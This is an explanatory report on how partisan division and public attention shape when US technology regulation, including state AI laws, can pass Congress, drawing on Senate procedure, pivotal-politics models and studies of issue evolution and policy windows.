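# Partisan division, public attention and the timing of technology regulation

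## What do partisan coding, salience and gridlock mean, and how does a US law pass?

The United States Congress tends to leave a new technology alone until the public notices it, because legislators have little time and little reason to spend it on something no voter or reporter is asking about. Widespread attention gives them a reason to act, but by then the two parties may have taken opposite sides, and a bill that one party unites against usually fails. Public attention may therefore both prompt a bill and lead to its defeat. If so, supporters have only a limited period, called a policy window, in which their proposal has both the attention and the votes to pass. Testing this idea requires first separating several concepts that people often conflate when they talk about politics.

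### The terms

*Salience* is how much attention the public, the press and politicians give an issue, whether or not they agree about it. It matters to lawmaking because Congress passes so few laws. *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (Axios, 2024) reports that the 118th Congress (2023–24) enacted 274 laws, the fewest since at least the 1980s, by the count of the website Legis1. Such counts miss bills that pass inside larger ones, but issues still have to compete for a place on the agenda. A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible event such as an accident, can make an issue a higher priority.

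*Partisan coding* means that people can tell which party favours regulating a technology and which opposes it, and take sides accordingly. A voter who knows where the parties stand but doesn't care does not meet this definition. People often learn the sides from an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about what position supporters should take. Disagreement alone is not partisan coding, because it may not follow party lines. For example, senators might split over a bill regulating power plants according to whether their states have any. If each party had senators on both sides, the bill could still draw votes from both parties.

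*Partisan capture* is the process by which party conflict comes to decide how government handles a technology. Partisan coding can exist without partisan capture, since a law may pass even when everyone knows which party likes it better. Partisan capture is easily confused with regulatory capture, which concerns industry. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the idea of regulatory capture, wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him and names AI among the sectors most exposed to regulatory capture, because the technology changes fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* welcomes as more precise. The industry must intend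 and bring about the result, and the regulation must repeatedly serve the industry over the public. Partisan capture needs no such intent, so a company that wants no new rules can gain from a fight between the parties without having influenced anyone.

Neither kind of capture is easy to diagnose from outcomes. Carpenter and Moss discuss the federal standard for cotton dust in workplaces, which hardly anyone tried to change once it was in force. The economist W. Kip Viscusi attributed this to the large firms, which had already paid to comply and benefited from a rule that kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss accept that he may be right, but argue that inertia, public support or the institutions that make any American law hard to change could also explain it. Similarly, the failure of a technology bill is not by itself evidence that the parties blocked it.

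*Gridlock* is failure to change the law on an issue that is on the agenda and that many legislators say needs action. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel reserves the word for cases where majorities in Congress, or the president, seem to prefer major legislation to the status quo but persistently fail to enact it. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, treats it as a matter of degree, defining it as the relative inability of government to enact significant proposals on its agenda. On any of these definitions, an issue that nobody has raised cannot be in gridlock. Attention puts issues on the agenda, so some association between attention and gridlock comes from the definition alone. For comparing famous technologies with obscure ones, it is therefore safer to look at how often laws pass.

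Division among politicians also differs from division among voters. Only legislators vote on bills, and they may split by party over a rule that most voters in both parties would accept. Voters can also push a legislator to break with his party. Brady and Volden give an example in *Revolving Gridlock*. In September 1988, Republican leaders in the Senate were blocking a rise in the minimum wage. John Chafee, a Republican senator from Rhode Island, faced a hard election in a state that generally favoured the rise, and he voted against his leaders. A poll showing that voters agree across party lines therefore affects a bill's chances only to the extent that legislators expect those voters to reward or punish them.

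### From bill to law

A federal bill has to pass every stage within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced, or start again. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages. The bill first goes to a committee. The committee's chair, who is always from the majority party, decides whether to take it up. If the chair does, the committee may hold hearings, and then meets to amend the text and decide by simple majority whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

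The bill then needs time on the floor. In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule. They send most bills through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. For a contested bill, they turn to the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the other nine to four. The committee writes terms of debate for that bill, which can then pass by a simple majority. A united majority party can therefore pass a bill in the House without any votes from the other party.

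In the Senate, a simple majority usually cannot force a final vote on a bill, because no rule lets it end debate. Opponents can therefore delay the vote indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. To stop them, sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of all senators agree, normally 60 of 100, debate can continue for at most 30 more hours, and the final vote then takes only a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that opponents can filibuster most bills at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. Often the threat of a filibuster is enough to block or change a bill, because the majority leader may never call it up or its sponsors may accept changes they dislike.

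That makes the filibuster's effect hard to measure. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the bills that the House sent to the Senate in three Congresses from 2017 on, more than 700 in each. Between 56% and 61% died without any action in the Senate, not even a hearing, and only 2% to 5% died on the Senate floor. But leaders would tend to leave a bill in committee if they expected it to fall short of 60 votes, and the figures do not separate those bills from the ones that interested nobody. The low share of floor deaths therefore does not show that the filibuster hardly matters.

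Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Overrides are rare, so in practice Congress has to address the president's objections beforehand.

The Constitution sets the threshold for overriding a veto, but the 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule, and a determined majority can get around it, as majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. President Trump has pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster for legislation to pass a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Democrats, who will have 56 seats from January 2027, disagree about reform, as Greene reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After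 Retaking the Senate?* (2026). Independent Voter News argues in *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) that abolition might gain them little before 2029, because Trump could veto what they passed.

### Krehbiel's pivots

Krehbiel worked out what these thresholds jointly imply. He gave the formal version in the article *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996) and a fuller one in *Pivotal Politics*. In his model, the hundred senators stand in a row, numbered from 1, the most liberal on some issue, to 100, the most conservative. Each has a favourite policy and likes other policies less the further they lie from it. Present law sits somewhere on the same line. The legislator in the middle of the row proposes a change or leaves the law alone. Any proposal must survive a possible filibuster and then a possible veto.

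Senator 41, together with the 40 senators to the left, can sustain a filibuster against any move to the right. Senator 60, with the 40 to the right, can do the same against any move to the left. If current law lies between the policies these two senators prefer, it cannot move in either direction. In Brady and Volden's example, the minimum wage is $4.25 and the twenty senators in the middle want it somewhere between $4.00 and $5.00. A majority may well want to raise it, but there are not sixty votes either to raise it or to cut it.

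The veto widens the stuck region. A conservative president needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto, so a move to the left must also satisfy senator 67, and the region runs from senator 41 to senator 67. Under a liberal president, it runs from senator 34 to senator 60. A president with centrist views widens it less, or not at all. Krehbiel calls the senators at the edges pivots, and the core of his theory is that policy changes only when the pivotal legislators prefer the new policy to the old.

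When present law lies outside the region, the same reasoning shows how far a bill can move it. For example, if the pivot's favourite policy is 10 on a made-up scale and present law is at 4, the pivot will accept anything closer to 10 than 4 is. A bill can therefore go almost as far as 16, where it would be no better for the pivot than present law. With the pivot at *f* and present law at *q*, the limit is 2*f* − *q*. This means the law can change a lot if it is badly outdated, but little or not at all if it is already moderate.

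Two predictions follow. Gridlock should occur even when one party holds Congress and the presidency, since the pivots are still there. And when laws do pass, they should pass with large coalitions, usually from both parties. The minimum wage fits these predictions reasonably well. It stood at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to the end of the decade, while liberals who wanted more lacked the votes to overcome a veto and conservatives who wanted less faced a filibuster. Inflation finally eased the gridlock by cutting the value of $3.35 until even many moderates found it too low. Changes in technology may have a similar effect. If a product changes while the statute governing it stays the same, legislators who were once content with the law may become dissatisfied.

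Magazinnik's lecture slides for *Introduction to the American Political Process* list the model's assumptions, which include a single dimension of disagreement, no interest groups and no parties. The lack of parties is the most awkward of these for this report. Partisan coding can still enter the model as a reason why senators' preferences change. For example, the senator in sixtieth place may stop supporting a bill after the parties take sides. But the model cannot represent a party leader who keeps a bill with 60 supporters off the floor. Because leaders can do this, willing pivots are necessary for a law but do not guarantee one.

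An invented example shows how large the effect could be. The majority party holds 53 seats in the Senate and the minority holds 47. A bill on some new technology has the support of 90% of the majority party and 40% of the minority, or about 66 votes, which is enough to overcome a filibuster but just short of what is needed to override a veto. Then the parties take opposing sides on the bill. Support rises to 95% in the majority party and drops to 5% in the minority, a gain of two or three votes and a loss of about sixteen. The total falls to about 53, so the bill fails even though more than half the Senate still supports it.

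Much weaker coding than that can still defeat the bill. Even with 95% of the majority party in favor, the bill needs about ten of the 47 minority senators, so it fails once their support falls much below a fifth. If the minority party champions the bill instead, the same percentages give about 63 votes before coding and about 47 after, which would lose even without a filibuster. The 1988 vote in which Chafee broke with his leaders also happened to end with 53 in favor, seven short of the 60 needed. The example assumes the size of the shift, and evidence is needed to show how often party division blocks laws in practice.

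### Ways round a separate vote

Rules can also come from outside Congress. States can pass their own laws, which apply unless federal law overrides them, which is called preemption. The president can instruct federal agencies by executive order, though the next president can revoke the order. Agencies can write binding rules, but only under powers Congress has already given them. Courts can apply existing law to a new technology when somebody brings a case.

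Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a must-pass bill, such as the yearly defence authorisation or a large spending package. Congress must still pass the larger bill, but the proposal avoids a separate vote on which the parties might take sides. This practice has become more common. Volden and Wiseman found that, of the Senate bills that got past committee, 36 became law inside larger packages in the Congress of 2017–18, compared with 102 in the Congress of 2021–22. They suggest that such packages may help overcome gridlock but make lawmaking less transparent.

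This is why the cases that follow are mostly American. Krehbiel describes the United States as having "the most intricate lawmaking system in the world", in the chapter that Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2012) reprint, and that intricacy gives a united minority party its power to block. In a parliament where the government commands a majority and there is no filibuster, a technology bill passes even if every opposition member votes against it. American cases are therefore a poor guide to how democracies in general regulate technology, but they are where party division has the best chance of stopping a law. They also matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, because the companies with the strongest models are American.

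## How does a new technology become a party issue?

The party divisions that can sink a bill in the Senate rarely exist when a technology is new. At that point neither party has a settled view, voters could not say where their representatives stand, and many representatives have not decided. Division usually begins when a prominent politician takes a position, which gives politicians in the other party a reason to oppose it. Voters who follow politics notice the difference, and if they care about the issue, they drift towards their own party's position. Interest groups and donors work out which party is more useful to them, and a politician who then changes sides risks losing their help. These steps can overlap or come out of order, and most issues never get past the beginning.

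### Politicians move first

In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) worked out much of this sequence from the history of racial desegregation. Issue evolution is their name for the process by which an issue and the party system reshape each other. In the late 1940s, Republicans in Congress voted more liberally on race than Democrats, whose party included the segregationist South. By 1980, Democrats were the more liberal party on race. Carmines and Stimson scored every desegregation vote in both chambers from 1945 to 1980 and compared the scores with opinion surveys to see whether politicians or voters had moved first.

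They tracked public opinion in several ways. *Clarity* is the share of people who say the Democrats are more liberal on desegregation, minus the share who say the Republicans are. *Affect* is how differently racial liberals and racial conservatives feel about the two parties in general. *Alignment* is the gap in racial attitudes between self-described Democrats and Republicans.

In 1960, pollsters asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. The Democrats got 22.7% and the Republicans 21.3%, a gap of only 1.4 points, while 55.9% saw no difference. The Senate had already begun to change in 1959, after liberal Democrats replaced a number of liberal northern Republicans in the 1958 elections, but voters did not reliably tell the parties apart on this issue until about 1964. In the statistical model, changes in the Senate predicted changes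 in voters' alignment four years later, and changes in the House predicted them two years later.

Once Carmines and Stimson included feelings about the parties in their model, neither clarity about the parties' positions nor votes in Congress had a separate effect on alignment. People had to see that the parties differed, and then feel differently about them as a result, before they changed allegiance. Partisan coding likewise involves both steps. The gap between the two parties' supporters also kept growing through the 1970s, when race was no longer prominent on the agenda, so a party divide can outlast the attention it first received.

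It is uncertain how far this applies to technology. Carmines and Stimson chose race because it had more power to realign the parties than any other issue of the period, and a rule about software or reactors will rarely stir voters as deeply. They also expected a four-year lag because they already knew that the Senate had moved in 1959 and voters in 1963, so the good fit is weaker confirmation than a successful prediction would be. Some divides may start below the party leadership, as the religious right's move into Republican politics perhaps did. Carmines and Stimson also insist that politicians cannot control the process. Leaders send many signals, voters ignore most of them, and the ones that catch on seem inevitable only in hindsight.

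A technology can become a party issue in the Senate years before Democratic and Republican voters disagree about it, so polls that find agreement among voters are weak evidence that a bill still has support from both parties in Congress.

### What happens when a president takes a side

*Dividers, not uniters* (2008), by the political scientist Frances Lee, examines whether senators split by party because the president has endorsed a policy, and not only because they disagree about it. It covers about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. According to Ezra Klein's New Yorker essay "The Unpersuaded", as excerpted by Longreads, nearly 4,000 of these votes concerned matters with no obvious liberal or conservative side, such as a mission to Mars. About a third of those votes fell along party lines when the president stayed out, compared with more than half when the president took a position. Tax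 increases and other issues that usually divide the parties divided them more sharply still.

Electoral incentives probably explain why a president's endorsement can turn the other party against a proposal. A president who wins a fight in Congress looks effective, which helps the president's party at the next election, so the other party has a reason to withhold its votes even from a proposal it doesn't much mind. The endorsement does persuade senators in the president's own party, but that may not make up for the votes it loses, since most bills in the Senate need votes from the other party as well.

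Presidents may endorse bills that the parties are already preparing to fight over, in which case the endorsement would be partly a symptom of the division. Lee controlled for the content of the issue and for other influences on party voting, and still found the parties farther apart on items from the president's agenda. Such controls cannot capture everything, such as how hard a fight senators expected before the president spoke. If only somewhat over half of the low-ideology votes followed party lines, then a large minority did not divide the parties even after the president took a position. An endorsement therefore makes a party split over a technology bill considerably more likely, but not certain.

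### How readily supporters follow

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested what people do when their party's position contradicts their own views. He gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong views on welfare, an invented newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Some read about a programme more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and a guaranteed job when the benefits ran out. Others read about one harsher than any in the country, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. Cohen separately varied whether the plan had the support of 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse.

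On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. Liberals did not favor the generous version any more than conservatives did, although in informal pilot tests liberals had preferred the generous version and conservatives the less generous one. The students seemed unaware of how much the parties' positions had affected their ratings. They rated the details of the plan as a strong influence on their opinion, at 5.71 out of 7, and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican as a weak one, at 3.25.

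These effects are very large, probably in part because of the study's design. The participants were a few dozen committed partisans at one university. The reports also quoted politicians from each side, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the party label from that of the arguments. The plan's content also had some effect. When Republicans were in favour, students on both sides liked the generous plan better than the harsh one (4.94 against 3.70). Cohen had not predicted this, and one of his explanations is that people trust a party more when it goes against its usual bias. If so, a technology bill might gain from sponsors in the party that voters expect to oppose it.

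Cohen explains the main effect by arguing that people use their group's judgement to understand what a policy is. In his fourth experiment, the party's position changed both the facts people assumed about the policy and the values they saw at stake. He expects the influence to be strongest when the policy is ambiguous and the group seems relevant to it. A new technology is ambiguous almost by definition, and whether party membership seems relevant depends largely on what leaders have already said about the technology.

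*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) examines how the distance between the parties changes the way people weigh arguments. Participants read strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Some also read that the parties leaned in opposite directions but were not far apart, and others that the parties were far apart and united. Participants who read that the parties were close tended to go with the stronger argument, even against their own party. Those who read that the parties were far apart followed their party even when it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in their opinions. An advocate with good evidence for a technology rule would therefore do better to present it before the parties have separated.

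People may also divide without any signal from a leader. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and colleagues gave some Americans a short, balanced text on nanotechnology and gave others none. Those who got no text held similar views of the technology, whatever their cultural outlook. Among those who read the text, people who favoured individualism and traditional hierarchy became more positive, and people with egalitarian and communal values became more negative. Kahan and colleagues sorted people by outlook, which only partly overlaps with party, and nanotechnology never became a major party issue in the United States. Still, the result means that even balanced information can expose a division that a politician may later use.

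Other experiments have found conditions that change how much party influences opinion. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook studied support for an energy law. Party's influence changed when they explicitly asked participants to form an accurate opinion. It also changed when they reported support that crossed party lines, but only if that support fell short of a consensus of both parties. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes an experiment by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow party cues, but encouragement to think harder had no measurable effect. The two findings about effort are in slight tension. Perhaps extra thought helps only when people have something other than the cue to think about, which they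 often won't on a technical bill that few voters will read about in detail.

All of these experiments showed people information they might never have come across in ordinary life. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, avoids that problem by using two real structural reforms in Finland as a natural experiment. Finns, like most citizens elsewhere, generally favour welfare policies, but voters' preferences shifted in response to the cuts when their own party had started them. Finland has many parties, so the habit of following one's party does not depend on a two-party contest like the American one.

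### Four triggers in the states

The closest evidence on AI itself comes from state legislatures. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022, when most politicians had little idea which side of the subject their party was on. They propose four triggers that can turn an unfamiliar issue into a familiar party fight:

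- the definition of the problem, since legislators may accept that an algorithm is opaque but disagree over whether it is racist
- the policy tool, which may be as light as a notice to consumers or as heavy as a ban
- the stakeholders who take part, such as academics, industry associations or civil rights groups
- the policy area in which the bill ends up, such as policing, insurance or education, each with its own history of party conflict.

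Part of their evidence comes from a survey, for which they emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Of the offices contacted, 129 took part, from 44 states. The parties gave similar answers to general questions. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant party difference, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

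The parties divided on the questions about how to oversee AI. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred less formal oversight or industry self-regulation. Support for building the government's own AI capacity and expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. They also ranked private companies much higher among those worth listening to.

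Legislators also divided by party over some uses of AI. About half of the Democrats (51%) thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of the Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. But the parties nearly agreed on personalised recommendations, such as those on social media platforms, at 53% and 48%. The legislators seem to have judged each use by their views of the police, the military or business, rather than treating AI as one issue.

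The sample contained only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties has to reach about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gaps on policing and weapons are well beyond that, but the gap on the automation of jobs is only 12 points, with 30% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans seeing more risk than benefit. For the same reason, finding no significant difference on a question is only modest evidence that the parties agreed.

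### From a unanimous vote to a party-line one

Jacobson and colleagues then traced several laws through hearings, floor debates and votes. In 2019 Idaho took up a bill on the algorithms that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that these tools were unbiased. Opponents denied that the tools were racially biased, and a defence lawyers' representative called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Chaney and the bill's other supporters then emphasised transparency instead. After the bill narrowly passed committee, legislators dropped the requirement about bias but kept a rule opening the tools' documentation to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

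A trade group for the companies that insure bail bonds helped draft the Idaho bill. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want rules for the algorithms. Jacobson and colleagues call such businesses "disrupted industries" and argue that they can persuade Republicans to support regulation because they already have lobbyists and allies in the legislature.

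Illinois legislators voted twice on AI in hiring, and the second vote addressed a different problem with a different policy tool. A 2019 law required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. It went through committee without debate or witnesses and passed with support from both parties. A 2021 amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. It passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, and some critics called the reporting a burden on small businesses.

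Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. It required insurers to test their own systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. A year later, Colorado passed a tougher law on facial recognition, which temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring the technology. Republicans split on that bill, and some who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics had supported it, and a police chiefs' association had encouraged a pause. Only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience.

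The heavier of the two Colorado laws won more Republican votes, which is evidence against a simple rule that Republicans accept light regulation and reject heavy regulation. But it is hard to say which trigger made the difference, because between 2021 and 2022 the witnesses changed, the policy area changed, and racial discrimination went from the central problem to one concern among several. With so few laws and four possible causes that tend to change together, the study identifies plausible mechanisms but does not measure their relative strength.

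Sponsors can influence several of these triggers at once by choosing which policy area to place a bill in. Jacobson and colleagues call this *subsystem shopping*, where a subsystem is a policy area and its usual participants, ideas and preferred solutions. The Colorado bill covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming purely a dispute about crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. Legislators who had been unenthusiastic about the bill then became interested, because they could now see it as a bill about how government uses AI.

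That freedom shrinks as interest groups become established. Jacobson and colleagues report that AI developers, whose early lobbying was scattered, have become more coordinated, and they expect the companies that AI disrupts to adapt or disappear. Once the groups on one side of an issue mostly fund one party, its legislators also risk losing donations by compromising, even if they were open to it when the issue was new.

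### The risk of a pseudo-consensus

Jacobson and colleagues also warn that early agreement on mild rules may be a pseudo-consensus, in which each party votes for the same text for incompatible reasons. A Democrat may support a notification rule as a first step towards stronger regulation, while a Republican may support it because it costs business little, implicitly approves the use of AI and might prevent stronger rules. They discover their disagreement when somebody proposes a second law. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, argued that notification alone might give employers cover to use AI without doing anything about discrimination.

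The survey fits this account, since legislators agreed on the risks but disagreed about formal regulation. The Illinois votes fit it less well. Only a small group of Republicans opposed the 2021 amendment, and a Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it in committee as "dipping our toe in the water". This suggests that the consensus had weakened after two years but had not collapsed. The warning is still a good reason not to assume that an easy vote on transparency will be followed by an easy one on licensing or liability.

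The study is also limited by who answered its survey and which laws it covered. Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and no one from California or Texas took part. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may well be more interested in regulating it than their colleagues. More importantly, Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, because enacted laws leave fuller records. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how often a trigger stopped a bill. The Colorado insurance law passed on a party-line vote because the majority party didn't need the other party's support. The same division would normally have stopped it in the US Senate, and a study of enacted laws would then have left it out.

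## Does public attention help a bill pass or hurt it?

Congress never gets round to considering most bills, so sponsors often want publicity, even at the risk of dividing the parties. Much of the research on how issues reach the agenda treats attention as what gets a stalled policy moving. Other writers argue that Democrats and Republicans cooperate best on bills that few people have heard of, in which case publicity may hurt a bill more than it helps.

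### How attention gets a bill moving

The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the idea of the policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. In his account, problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. A problem may get worse for years without officials treating it as urgent, and specialists may have a proposal ready that nobody in power wants. A window opens when an event such as an accident or an election makes officials look for a solution. An advocate who already has one can then attach it to the problem. Schuck (2025) points out in *Braking for Immigrants?*, a thesis on immigration bills, that the window may soon close, partly because the press moves on to another story.

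Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters that open some of these windows. One such focusing event was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Officials and the public learn of such an event at almost the same time, so the agencies and companies that usually manage the issue cannot choose when people discuss it. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland found that an event did more to change the agenda where organised groups were ready to use it. For example, Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

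Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain both the long wait and the sudden change with a theory they call *punctuated equilibrium*. Legislators can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most policies to specialists in committees, agencies and industry, who change them slowly if at all. When attention to an issue rises, outsiders get involved and define the problem differently, and the specialists lose control. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues typically followed an issue for about 50 years, long enough to see both "peaceful incrementalism and jarring change".

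Bills can also fail despite heavy public attention. In 2018 the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the southern border. By Schuck's figures, cable-news coverage of "family separation" rose more than thirtyfold that June. Politicians in both parties wanted the families reunited. President Trump signed an order meant to end the practice, but none of the bills on the issue got past the first stages in Congress.

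Public interest may run out before Congress acts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first only experts worry about a problem, even though it is often at its worst then. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem. People then realise what significant progress would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a long period of only occasional attention. By this reasoning, a bill that is ready while the public is enthusiastic has an advantage over one that takes years to draft, because people don't yet have a clear idea of its costs.

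*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that organisational activity in government was greatest when public concern was highest or immediately afterwards. But reorganising an agency is easier than passing a law that regulates an industry, so this finding does not settle how attention affects a contested bill.

### Who benefits when nobody is watching

Fewer people take part in the politics of obscure policies. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. A hostile takeover, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers, can put many people out of work, yet voters rarely follow the rules that govern it. Parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of the issue, and organised managers got to make the rules. The closing chapter, *Business Power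 and Democratic Politics*, gives the main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Managers owe much of this influence to their expertise. Politicians who know little about a technical subject hand it to a committee, and companies employ or appoint many of its members. Publicity weakens that advantage without removing it. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on inheritance tax, after persuading the press that the tax would destroy small and medium-sized firms. He also points out that public attention restrains business only if people get the same news, which they do less than they used to.

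Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, studied 666 votes in the US House between 2005 and 2018. For each vote, they estimated what a representative's constituents wanted and how much campaign money the representative had received from interest groups that wanted the opposite. Representatives voted with their constituents 74.1% of the time. On ordinary days, representatives who had received about $11,000 more from these groups were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote against their constituents. When a natural disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting dominated the news, they were 20.8 points more likely to do so.

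That comparison is unusually informative because an earthquake has nothing to do with the bill before the House. Majority leaders seem to have scheduled some contested bills just after such events when the parties shared power, but the effect was about as large on votes that scheduling probably didn't influence. The measure of what constituents wanted is weaker, because it comes from campaign donors, who are richer than most voters. Still, Balles and colleagues found that it matched Californian ballot results and election surveys well. Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman, described the same calculation in an interview they quote, saying that if nobody else cares much about an issue, "the special interest will get its way".

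### The "Secret Congress" argument

In Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021), Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argue that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public is not watching. When a well-known bill passes with votes from both parties, the president looks successful, and members of the other party who voted for it may face a primary challenger. They run little risk by voting for a bill that primary voters have never heard of. Yglesias and Bazelon also cite Lee's finding that senators split more by party when the president takes a side. This supports their argument about presidents but is less direct evidence about the public, since a president can endorse something that few voters notice.

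The rest of their evidence is a list of laws. In the last two years of the Obama administration, Congress rewrote federal school policy, authorised $305 billion for infrastructure and banned plastic microbeads from beauty products, with large majorities from both parties and little publicity. Under Trump, it tightened the rules on shell companies and agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of potent greenhouse gases. Yglesias and Bazelon contrast these laws with well-known failures to legislate on background checks for gun buyers, immigration and health care.

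These are only examples, and the authors picked them after the bills had passed. A fair test would also count the many obscure bills that failed. Obscurity is also hard to separate from lack of controversy. Perhaps few people noticed the microbead ban because few objected to it.

One of their contrasting cases, President Biden's infrastructure plan, later became a problem for the theory. When they wrote, the press was covering every meeting about the plan and the parties were still fighting over it, but the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act passed that November with votes from both. Daniel Stid, writing on the last day of that Congress, listed it among the achievements of the "secret" Congress, along with the Respect for Marriage Act. If laws as well known as these count as secret, it is hard to see what would disprove the theory. He may mean only that members negotiated out of public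 view, which is a more plausible but more modest claim, because a bill can be famous while its sponsors bargain in private.

The argument is compatible with Culpepper's, because his is mainly about who decides what the rules say. A technology bill that gets little public attention might attract votes from both parties while giving the industry more influence over its text. If the industry opposed the bill altogether, the lack of attention might make it easier to defeat.

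Two studies of news coverage offer limited support for the view that publicity hurts a bill. Michelle Wolfe (2012) studied how long bills took to become law in the 2005–06 Congress. Bills with more coverage took longer to pass, though this effect faded over time for heavily covered bills. Wolfe attributes the delay to new participants and new definitions of the problem entering the debate. Delay can stop a bill from passing at all, because bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress. But Wolfe looked only at bills that became law, so her results cannot show how many failed because of the coverage.

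Schuck analyzed immigration bills from 2009 to 2020, including those that failed. Total coverage of immigration had no significant effect on whether bills passed, but coverage that used the phrase "illegal immigration" was associated with a slightly lower chance of passage. Only 20 of the 1,459 bills passed, and bills that remained pending longer had more time to accumulate coverage, so the analysis is weak evidence for any effect. It does suggest that the way the news describes an issue may matter more than the amount of coverage.

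### The trade-off in numbers

An invented model helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a technology bill comes up in four successive two-year Congresses while public attention to it keeps rising. Its chance of passing in each Congress is the chance that it gets floor time multiplied by the chance that it keeps enough votes from both parties. Attention raises the chance of floor time, but in the main version of the model it also leads the parties to take sides.

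| Session | Chance of floor time | Chance that cross-party votes remain | Chance of passing | Chance of passing if votes stay at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| All four | | | about 50% | about 84% |

The bill's overall chance of passing is 1 minus the product of its chances of failing in each session (0.92 × 0.79 × 0.76 × 0.91), or about 50%. Nearly three-quarters of that chance comes from the second and third sessions, which are this bill's policy window. By the fourth session, the bill will almost certainly reach the floor but be defeated there.

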